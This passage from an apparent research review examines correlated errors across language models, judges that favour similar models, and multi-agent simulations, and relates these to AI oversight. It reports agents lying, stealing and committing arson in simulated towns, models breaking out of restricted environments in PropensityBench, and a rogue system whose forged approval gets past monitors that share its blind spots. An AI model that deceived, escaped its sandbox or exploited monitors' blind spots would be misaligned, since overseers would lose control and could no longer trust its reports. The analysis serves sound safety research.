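*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also counts the questions that models get right, so it corrects for chance differently. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, their agreement beyond chance is half the maximum possible, because (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

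Researchers already used this calculation under the name "error consistency". Goel and colleagues changed it in two ways and called their version CAPA. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. Two models that give option A 51% and 49% therefore no longer count as opposites.

They took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and it also seemed to hold for a few models with an unusual architecture. It can't be explained only by companies releasing several versions of one model, since the comparison left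 out pairs from the same developer.

Hubinger expected advanced systems to be alike partly because developers would copy each other. These two studies support that prediction, at least for exam questions, but neither tested whether copying explains the similarity. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since.

### Buying a model from another developer

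Kohli's finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones came from a test with 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer most of 100 people had given counted as right. All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and wrong on 51. If they had been independent, the expected number of pairs they all got wrong would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

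The nine judges came from seven model families, but this helped very little. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Suppose the company's invoice screeners were correlated to the same degree and each missed 10% of forgeries:

| First and second screener | Correlation | Forgeries that both miss |
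|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1% |
| Average pair from different families | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Average pair from one family | 0.44 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Two copies of one model | 1 | 10% |

A second model from another developer would catch more than half of what the first one missed, which may well be worth paying for. But a different model from the same developer would do nearly as well, and pairing Claude with Gemini would do worse than either.

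When Kohli told the judges to reason step by step before answering, they became less independent, with their average correlation rising from 0.39 to 0.46. Changing the wording of the instructions or the order of the options made almost no difference.

Kohli also estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on these tasks. The comparison favors people because the answer most people gave was treated as correct. A mistake shared by most people therefore couldn't be counted as a mistake, and the models may have been right in some of the 51 cases where all of them were marked wrong.

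*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence, with ten openly available judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while those of different models averaged 0.24. In this comparison, using a different model instead of retraining the same one lowered the correlation by only about a third.

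These judges all chose from a short list, which limits the ways they can be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this by asking for Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at hard-to-find quantities, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. A guess can be far too high or far too low, so the models' errors could differ widely. But across 105 pairs of small models, the average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after allowing for a few questions with extreme answers. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families. Averaging the answers of all 15 models didn't reduce the bias at all, whereas it would have made the bias almost four times smaller if the models' biases had been independent.

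### Models that mark other models

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Errors the two models share distort the marks in a predictable way. Suppose the judging model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and marks the other model's answer right when it matches its own.

- A weaker model gets 60 questions right, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on the judge's 20 bad questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 12 of them. The judge awards 72 marks instead of 60.
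- A stronger model gets 90 right, including all 80 that the judge gets right. It shares 6 wrong answers with the judge. The judge awards 86 marks instead of 90.

Kim and colleagues found that judges on both leaderboards overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. The judges often inflated scores most for models from their own developer.

Goel and colleagues found the same kind of favouritism when 9 judges marked written answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the exam, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, including models from other families, and this held even among models of similar accuracy.

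*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges from four model families on pairs of answers and found that judges from each family favoured that family's answers. Much of this preference seemed to come from how likely the judge would have been to write the answer. This finding is evidence for the doubt about *AM-Bench*'s OpenAI judge.

If a company uses one model to check another's work, the checker is least likely to flag the mistakes it would have made itself. Developers face the same problem when they use today's models to oversee the next generation.

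Differences can also help when one model trains another, because the weaker model's answers can contain information the stronger one lacks. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The difference in accuracy between the models explains some of this, but a weaker link between different mistakes and improvement remained after the researchers allowed for it.

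### Twenty employers, one pile of CVs

Kim and colleagues also tested the old worry about job applicants. They had 20 models score 60 real CVs against 30 real job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants for a job.

If 20 employers each interviewed a random 25% of applicants, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰ chance of getting no interviews, or about 0.3%. If all 20 used the same model, they would all reject the same 75%. When the employers used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Using different models therefore shut out far fewer people than using one model would have, but many more than independent choices would have.

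Being shut out isn't always a mistake, since some applicants may suit none of the jobs. The simulation also let employers interview the same popular applicants without running out of places, so Kim and colleagues ran a second version with 30 employers that could each hire only one person. If a popular applicant took a job elsewhere, the employer made an offer to somebody else.

In this version, similarity had some benefits. When every employer used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the same few people had several offers to choose from. People who could send many applications also had less of an advantage. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

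The employers did worst with a single model picked at random. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five developers. Those models were more alike than randomly selected ones, but their greater accuracy made up for the similarity.

### Is time always a river?

Unlike exam questions or tasks involving CVs, many requests have no better or worse answers, so a model could reply in countless ways without being wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 such requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 replies from each model to each request.

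"Artificial Hivemind" compared replies from different models using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Texts with very similar embeddings score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Replies from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began advertisements for a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

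Jiang and colleagues showed that replies to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity, but any two sensible replies to the same request will have something in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the original replies and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the low end of the range Jiang and colleagues had found between models.

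Part of the effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while the replies in the original study scored that high two to three times as often. The models did also use river metaphors often. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of metaphors, rivers and weavers, but when Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original replies, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving.

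People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might do it nearly as often as models do, but neither study measured whether they do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

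The similarity of models' answers also depends on the request. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever metaphor most language models would choose. Among the replies they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise, so some of the measured variety may have been in wording rather than ideas.

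None of this shows that models will fail on the same cases. Writing about rivers is not an error, and two models that both do it may make quite different mistakes when they screen invoices. Researchers have to measure both similarity in writing and shared failures in the same models to learn whether the two are connected.

### Measuring shared failure in 38 models

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models in all 703 possible pairs. It measured how differently the two models in each pair wrote, using the same 100 open-ended requests as Jiang and colleagues, and how often both failed on the same questions in ten unrelated test sets, in subjects such as mathematics and science.

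Their measure of shared failure works like this:

1. Every model answers each question five times. For any two models, this gives up to 25 pairings of an answer from one with an answer from the other.
2. They discard the pairings in which both answers are right. Of the rest, they count the share in which both models give the same wrong answer.
3. They work out how often both models would be wrong by chance. If the models are wrong with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and at least one is wrong, the chance that both are is *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> / (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>).
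4. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. They look at the other 36 models and calculate how often two wrong answers to the same question match.
5. They multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 to get the expected share, then calculate (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

For example, suppose one model is wrong 40% of the time and another 30%. Among pairings of their answers where at least one is wrong, both would be wrong 0.12 / 0.58 = 21% of the time by chance. If wrong answers from the other models match half the time, the two models would be expected to give the same wrong answer in about 10% of these pairings. If they do so in 20%, their score is (0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), about 0.11. A score of 0 would mean no more shared failure than chance predicts.

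Step 4 improves on counting the wrong options. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer and two silly ones, models will often agree on the tempting one, and this baseline allows for that. But step 3 uses each model's error rate over a whole set of questions. If some questions are much harder than others, both models will tend to fail on those, and the score counts that as shared failure too.

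### Compressing two replies together

To measure how differently two models write, Tieman and Markou used file compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns. If two replies have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. Where C is the compressed size and *xy* is reply *x* followed by reply *y*, the distance between them is

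[C(*xy*) − the smaller of C(*x*) and C(*y*)] / the larger of C(*x*) and C(*y*)

If the replies take 400 and 500 bytes separately and 750 together, the distance is (750 − 400) / 500 = 0.7.

Two replies can also seem far apart just because one uses more capital letters or punctuation. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the order of the bytes in every reply, measured the distances between the scrambled versions, and removed the part of the original distances that the scrambled ones could predict. The remainder depended on how each model orders its text. They take this as a clue that the models produce text differently, though it doesn't show what happens inside them.

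Pairs of models with a greater distance of this kind had lower shared-failure scores. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their replies. It was negative on all ten sets of questions, although on six of them the result could have been due to chance. The average score fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the most different group.

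Tieman and Markou measured difference in meaning with embeddings and found that it predicted almost nothing by itself. Its correlation with shared failure was −0.019 after they allowed for accuracy, and the average score was 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 among the pairs furthest apart. They point out that models can reach similar meanings by different processes, or different meanings by similar ones. Two pupils with the same teacher may write quite different poems and still make the same mistake in algebra. A company that tests whether two models say different things in conversation may therefore learn very little about whether they will miss the same forgery.

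A correlation of −0.216 is weak, though, and accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how the pairs rank. It also depends on choices in the analysis. Without the scrambling step, pairs that were further apart had slightly more shared failure, not less. Before Tieman and Markou allowed for meaning, the correlation was −0.148, and with a simpler adjustment for accuracy that didn't use ranks, it was −0.026. They haven't yet tested whether choosing models that are far apart makes a group more reliable, so for now the method is more useful for choosing which pairs to test than for deciding which pair to rely on.

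### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the tests. Kim and colleagues' questions came from MMLU, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU questions are flawed, with problems such as an incorrect answer key or unclear wording. In a sample of virology questions, the figure was 57%.

If all 6.5% had incorrect keys, two models that knew the right answer to every question would each score 93.5% and agree on every supposed error. Bad keys would make up a much smaller share of weaker models' errors. They can therefore make models seem to share more errors as they improve, and may explain part of the trend Kim and colleagues found.

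Mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to explain all of the error that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of its questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

Researchers disagree more about whether differences in difficulty explain shared failures. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, uneven difficulty is enough to make separate systems fail together. Kohli tested this by grouping the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them. Differences in difficulty between the groups explained only about 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel of judges and a panel of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent ones. Goel and colleagues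 also found that similarity between models rose only slightly on harder questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reached a very different result with 72 models. Once its analysis accounted for some questions being harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed less than expected. The result also depended on which models the analysis included.

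The disagreement may come from two meanings of "hard". Kohli measured what people find hard, while *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* counts a question as hard if models tend to get it wrong. The questions that models tend to get wrong can be very different from the ones people find hard. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* tested 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. The correlation between two models' results was between 0.39 and 0.58, but the correlation between a model's results and those of human candidates was only 0.09 to 0.13.

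If "hard" means that most models fail, correcting for difficulty removes the shared failures that worry someone buying a second checker. If a forged invoice fools every screener, the company loses the money whether we call the invoice hard or the screeners alike. The correction is useful for finding pairs of models that agree more than models generally do, but it can't show that models are independent.

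What the company should do depends on why the models fail on the same cases. If people find those cases easy, the company can send some of them to a human checker, who will catch much of what the models miss. If a case is hard for people too, the company needs better evidence, which it might get by phoning the supplier. If the answer key is wrong, the models have no shared fault to fix.

### From wrong answers to harmful acts

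Models that choose many of the same wrong answers on an exam may still differ in how readily they do harm, such as blackmailing an executive. Zhang and colleagues' ten models differed widely in how readily they did harm.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tested how inclined models were to use dangerous capabilities while acting as agents, in areas including cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Most weaknesses varied from model to model, but nearly all the models had high rates of a few kinds of action, such as breaking out of a restricted environment into the host computer or dominating other agents. Some models justified their harmful actions by weighing benefits against risks, and others by blaming the pressure they were under.

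High rates in every model are a problem even if the models fail independently. Two models that each break out in 70% of the same tests will both break out in at least 40% of them, even if their failures overlap as little as possible. To find out whether harmful acts are also correlated, researchers would need to compare models scenario by scenario, as Kim and colleagues did with exam questions, and check whether the scenarios in which one model acts harmfully are also the ones in which others do.

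In some jobs, a wrong answer is itself the harmful failure. A model that approves payments or checks another model for signs of misbehavior does harm when it lets through something it should stop. The studies of AI judges are fairly direct evidence about this kind of work, although they used sentences and chatbot replies rather than fraud. They give more reason to worry that several models will miss an attack than that several models will attack at once.

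Shared errors are also poor evidence of shared goals. Two doctors who trained from the same outdated textbook can misdiagnose the same patients even if their goals differ. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity could help AI agents cooperate or scheme, but they didn't test either. These studies don't show that models that miss the same exam questions would cooperate with one another.

Still, a rogue system can succeed without other systems' cooperation if the ones watching it have the same blind spot. Suppose the purchasing system forges an approval for extra servers. If this kind of forgery fools both developers' models, the scheduling system will let the servers through even if it isn't cooperating. The manager can test for this without knowing either system's goals, by giving both models a few hundred forged approvals and counting how many fool both.

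## What happens when different models share an environment?

Testing two models on the same few hundred forged approvals shows which forgeries both accept. It can't show how the models would affect each other in a shared environment, because neither sees what the other does during the test. For example, a scheduling system might behave well for months and then start to retaliate against a purchasing system that keeps taking its servers.

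A few research groups have put agents running different models into one simulated environment and compared them with groups of agents that all run the same model. The figures from the best-known of these experiments give little support to the claim it gave rise to, that a well-behaved model began to behave badly because of the other models around it.

### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated five towns for 15 days each. Every town had the same ten residents with the same jobs, such as Kade the risk researcher and Flora the resource strategist. In four towns, a single model controlled all ten residents. In the fifth, Gemini and Grok controlled three each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini controlled two each.

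An agent's energy drained constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents earned these by describing their achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also steal credits, punch each other and set fire to buildings. The researchers told the agents that these acts were criminal, but also told them to prefer action to talk, and listed punching and intimidation among the ways to regain "influence", another need that agents had to keep replenishing. Agents therefore had more incentive to commit crimes in these towns than they would in most workplaces.

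| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None; all died within about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | None; all died within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A low total doesn't mean that a town did well. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke a rule, but they neglected to keep themselves alive. The Claude agents committed no crimes but told more confirmed lies than those in any other town. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, when the town's credit records showed that it still had some. One lie told to five neighbours counts as five cases, so the 18 cases came from only a few episodes.

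Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run of each. They say the broad outcome was the same every time, though the numbers varied. The reported runs are therefore enough to support the contrast between 683 crimes and none, but not small differences between towns, and the claim about Claude depends on a very small difference.

### Did the mixed town corrupt Claude?

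Euronews (2026) reported that Claude agents in the mixed town contributed to the crime, though they were peaceful in their own society. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. In Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, the researcher Deepak Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way.

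The figures for each model show how much changed:

| Model | Violation rate in its own town | Violation rate in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% of actions | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

Claude's violation rate rose, but only to three in 8,168 actions. The two Claude agents took roughly half of all actions in the mixed town and committed about 1% of the violations.

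Kade, a Claude agent, committed all three violations during one quarrel with the Gemini agent Flora. By day 10, Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived through the same arson campaign and committed no violations in about 4,000 actions. The researchers' definition of a crime covers punches, thefts and arson but not threats, so by that definition Kade committed two crimes. Because the three acts belong to one quarrel, they are closer to one event than to three. The evidence that mixing corrupted Claude is therefore one event in one run of the mixed town, compared with none in one run of the Claude town.

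Kade's stealing also looks more like retaliation than contagion. An agent that had picked up a habit of stealing would presumably steal from anyone with credits, but Kade stole only from the agent that had burned its home. Nobody burned anything in the Claude town, so Kade may have had the same disposition there but no reason to act on it. Claude Opus 4.6 also retaliated against defectors in Affonso's games.

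Researchers could distinguish retaliation from contagion by putting one scripted arsonist into a town where every other agent runs Claude. It would be retaliation if the Claude agents attacked only the arsonist, but if they went on to rob each other, their behavior could fairly be called contagion.

Claude agents told fewer confirmed lies in the mixed town, although they committed more violations. At the rate of the Claude town, two Claude agents would have told three or four confirmed lies over the 15 days. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 lies in the mixed town, and none came from a Claude agent. These numbers are too small to show that mixing made Claude more honest, but this evidence is about as strong as the evidence that mixing made Claude commit more violations.

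Grok's behavior changed more than any other model's, and it improved. The three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, when they would have committed about 105 at the rate of the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". The first description fits the data better, since two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

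*Emergence World* recommends testing models in the kinds of mixture where people will use them, and that advice still holds. A tester who watched only the Claude town would not have learned that Claude might respond to arson by stealing.

### Fewer crimes and fewer survivors

If every agent in the mixed town had broken rules as often as its model did in its own town, there would have been about 385 violations instead of 237. Mixing seems to have reduced violations by more than a third, mostly because of Grok. Emergence AI suggests that a mixed population may partly mitigate runaway escalation.

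Fewer agents survived in the mixed town, however, than the results from the single-model towns would predict. All the Claude and Gemini agents survived in their own towns, and all the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents died in theirs. If mixing had made no difference, the two Claude agents and three Gemini agents in the mixed town would have survived, but only three agents did. The survivors apparently included both Claude agents, because they wrote a welcome letter to a new resident the survivors hoped to create. If so, at least two of the three Gemini agents died. Agents could die by a vote of the town as well as from lack of energy, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

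The mixed town's crime total climbed steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues wonder whether the population had developed some restraint. The deaths of seven of the ten agents are a simpler explanation, since Emergence AI says the total levelled off when they died.

The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, but the company announced 352 crimes. The two totals may use different definitions or come from different runs. The paper also gives Flora 28 acts of arson in one place and 56 in another. So the estimate that mixing models cut crime by a third is rough, and the reduction would be much smaller using the company's total. The finding about Claude is firmer, because the paper describes each of Kade's three acts.

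### Was it the model or the job?

The mixed town had several models, but it also differed from the others in who did which job. The conflict mediator was told to manufacture "productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontations, and the resource strategist was told to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Grok held both jobs in its own town, where the violence began when the intelligence specialist punched the mediator, who hit back within a minute. Gemini held both jobs in the mixed town. Some of Grok's improvement there may therefore have come from having calmer work and fewer other Grok agents to fight.

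Akkil and colleagues reply that different models behaved differently in the same job. As the risk researcher, Claude broke rules in 0.07% of its actions in the mixed town, and Grok in 3.6% in the Grok town. This suggests that the model matters, but the two risk researchers also had very different neighbours.

To deal with this, researchers can rotate the models through the jobs, as Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) did in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They simulated a social network of 20 to 40 agents that posted and commented on one another's posts. Each agent had a persona copied from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and ran on one of five openly available models from different developers. Across 214 simulations, they moved the models from persona to persona. They never told an agent which model another agent ran on.

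Agents of every model commented on agents running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b more than random commenting would produce. The average excess was +0.39, or 39% more than chance. For example, if 30% of comments went from Qwen agents to gpt-oss agents where chance would give 20%, the excess would be 0.30 / 0.20 − 1 = +0.5. Agents of every model, including Magistral's own, commented less than expected on agents running Mistral's Magistral-Small.

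This is some evidence against a general loyalty among agents that run the same model. The gpt-oss agents favoured each other, but the other agents all favoured them too, and the Magistral agents avoided each other. It also shows that four models can have unequal influence in a population split evenly among them. One model's agents may get far more attention than the rest, and their mistakes will then reach more of the other agents.

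Roytburg and Ippolito also report that the model explained more of the variation in comments per post as the mixture grew, from 10.2% with two models to 15.6% with three and 31.7% with four. But the simulations with four models always included both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular, while only one in ten of the possible pairs and three in ten of the possible trios include both. Much of the increase could come from having both present, so adding a fifth or sixth model might not strengthen the effect further.

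Tests of single agents can also fail to predict how a group will behave, even when every agent in it runs the same model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of 24 agents playing a game in which random pairs scored points for choosing the same word. When the choice was between "her" and "his", the Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while the GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference. A developer who tested one agent of each would have thought the models interchangeable. In a mixed group, Qwen and GPT agents would push toward different words, but the study included only groups of one model.

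Groups of agents running one model also tend to be more uniform than groups of people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people on a grid played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The share of rounds in which each participant cooperated had a standard deviation of 0.17 among people and 0.07 among agents running one Llama model. Average cooperation varied widely across nine models on the same grid, but the members of each group stayed fairly alike.

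### Seven agents and a scarce resource

Uniformity is a problem when agents need to do different things, for instance when ten cars want to charge at four charging points. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a simple case in which seven agents share a resource that can serve a fixed number of them per round. Each agent decides whether to try for it or hold back, without knowing the capacity. If more agents try than the resource can serve, it overloads, and the agents that held back score a point. Otherwise, those that tried score a point.

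The agents ran six small, old models from three families: GPT-2, Pythia and OPT. A decision worked like this:

1. The model saw how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number.
2. Outside software, which knew the capacity, turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room.
3. A setting between 0 and 1, the agent's disposition, fixed how far it followed that forecast. If the forecast gave a 70% chance of room, an agent at 1 would try 70% of the time and an agent at 0 would do the opposite, trying 30% of the time.
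4. The software tossed a coin with that weighting.

Johnson spread the agents' dispositions evenly from 0 to 1 and, in some versions, let them change with experience. Different models with learning caused a lot of overload when the resource could serve fewer than half the agents, and almost none when it could serve clearly more than half. Agents that decided independently at random, each trying to use the resource with a probability of capacity divided by seven, did best when the resource was scarce. This ranking reversed at a capacity of about half the population, including in runs with 11 and 15 agents.

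Half is the turning point because, if all seven forecasts agree, the followers and the contrarians cancel out, and on average half the agents try, whatever the capacity. The next table gives the chance of overload if each agent independently tries half the time, and if each tries at the rate that matches the capacity.

| Capacity | Each agent tries half the time | Each agent tries with probability capacity ÷ 7 |
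|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 32% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 23% | 36% |
| 5 | 6% | 36% |

The columns cross between capacities of 3 and 4, at half the population of seven. With a capacity of 1, the first method gives an overload rate of 94%, and Johnson's most elaborate agents overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time. A population whose demand stays near half its size will overload a small resource and fit easily within a large one, but it will also leave part of the large one unused. With room for five and demand of three or four, one or two places usually stay empty, which a measure that counts only overloads doesn't capture.

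Johnson explains the crossover through "tribes", groups of agents with similar dispositions that act together. Seven agents typically split into two opposing tribes of three, plus one loner. A tribe of three overloads a resource that serves two but not one that serves four. In the most elaborate version, extra software let agents join others like themselves. With 15 agents, this reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when the resource could serve six and raised it by about 9 points when it could serve ten.

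According to Johnson, tribes help in a shortage because they limit how many agents move together. If agents in a group always choose alike and the groups are independent, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 19 for the usual split (3² + 3² + 1²) and 49 for a single herd (7²). But smaller swings reduce overload only if average demand is below capacity. If demand averages three or four and the resource serves two, smaller swings keep it overloaded more of the time. Johnson's explanation is therefore less convincing than the measured benefit of tribes.

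### Compared with what?

The finding that diversity makes shortages worse depends heavily on the comparison. Johnson labels the agents that did best in a shortage "identical", but those agents chose at random, with the right odds already set. No agent running a model started with the right odds. Identical models that learned from experience did worst of all in a shortage, because as many as seven could make the same choice at once. Compared with them, different models reduced overload.

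Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging points give the cars identical cheap software. That would work if the software made an independent random choice for each car, with a two-in-seven chance of trying to charge. But identical software that learned from the same record of past demand could send all seven cars at once.

The design also makes it hard to attribute the results to the models themselves, because the agents took sides according to dispositions the experimenter had assigned. One OPT model regularly joined the Pythia models instead of the other OPT model because its starting disposition was closer to theirs.

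Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tried a similar game with commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, this time telling the agents the capacity. When four agents shared a resource that could serve two, deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it 31% of the time. The developers' smaller models overloaded it 54% of the time and their larger ones 73%. Demand still bunched even with several developers' models in the experiment. The comparison of sizes is less certain because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how much randomness they added.

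Those personalities made a bigger difference than size. With three agents and room for one, cautious agents overloaded the resource 25% of the time, about as often as coin flips with the right odds would. Optimists overloaded it 89% of the time. Agents told to do the opposite of what most others would do overloaded it 70% of the time, presumably because they all tried to be different in the same way. A company that buys three developers' models and gives them all the same instructions may lose much of the variety among them.

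### Giving copies different numbers

If agents cause problems by responding alike to the same information, giving them different information may help. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, using groups of 16 agents running the same model. Each agent had a job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A, which could process six jobs per round, or server B, which could process two.

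In one version, agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the last round. All 16 chose server A, which rejected ten of them. Those ten all switched to server B, which was idle, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, the jobs finished sooner.

In another version, A had broken down and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine jobs remained, with one round to go. The researchers showed the agents a record of a successful request to A, and in all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A. Six jobs got through, whereas seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight. Each agent had drawn a sensible conclusion from accurate information, but because they all drew the same one, two jobs failed that could have been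 completed.

The researchers then put a number in each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. In some groups every agent had the same number, and in others the numbers differed. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the requests across both servers and more jobs finished, although the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed. Even an arbitrary difference between copies can therefore prevent some collisions. For a company whose coding and help-desk systems run the same model and compete for the same servers, adding such numbers is much cheaper than buying a second model. A forged approval would still fool both copies, though, because the numbers don't remove weaknesses they share.

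### Traders that react alike

In a market, shared information can be helpful or harmful depending on whether it is true. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first asked whether different models trade alike for reasons other than the value of what they are trading:

1. Seven models each decided how much to buy or sell in 64 situations, which varied the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions.
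2. For each model, the researchers fitted a line that predicted its trades from the gap between price and value. The part that the line couldn't predict might come from following trends, for example, or reacting to the analysts.
3. They correlated these unexplained parts for each of the 21 possible pairs of models.
4. They tested whether the correlation depended on the pair's average capability or on whether one company had made both models.

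Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and capability strongly predicted similarity whether the researchers measured it with a broad exam or with users' ratings of chatbot answers. Sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference. The shared part of the behaviour was large enough that averaging over any number of such models could never reduce the variance of the unexplained part below about half that of a single model. The same kind of limit applies to a panel of correlated judges.

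Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures. Their evidence about capability is better than their evidence about providers. They list eight models, two from each of four developers, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same developer, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 21 pairs also aren't independent observations, since each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could shift the result.

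Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, did find that models from the same developer agreed somewhat more on wrong answers, though on one leaderboard accuracy mattered more than developer. The two studies are compatible if sharing a developer has an effect too small to detect with seven models. They also measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked at wrong answers, while the other study looked at trades that the price gap doesn't explain, which aren't necessarily mistakes. Both suggest that rival companies' best models may be more alike than a buyer would expect from their names.

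A buyer can't use either result to judge whether models from two developers are less alike than two copies of one model. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's answers over five tries and compared only different models. Two copies of one model could easily be more alike than any pair they compared.

### When every trader reads the same false news

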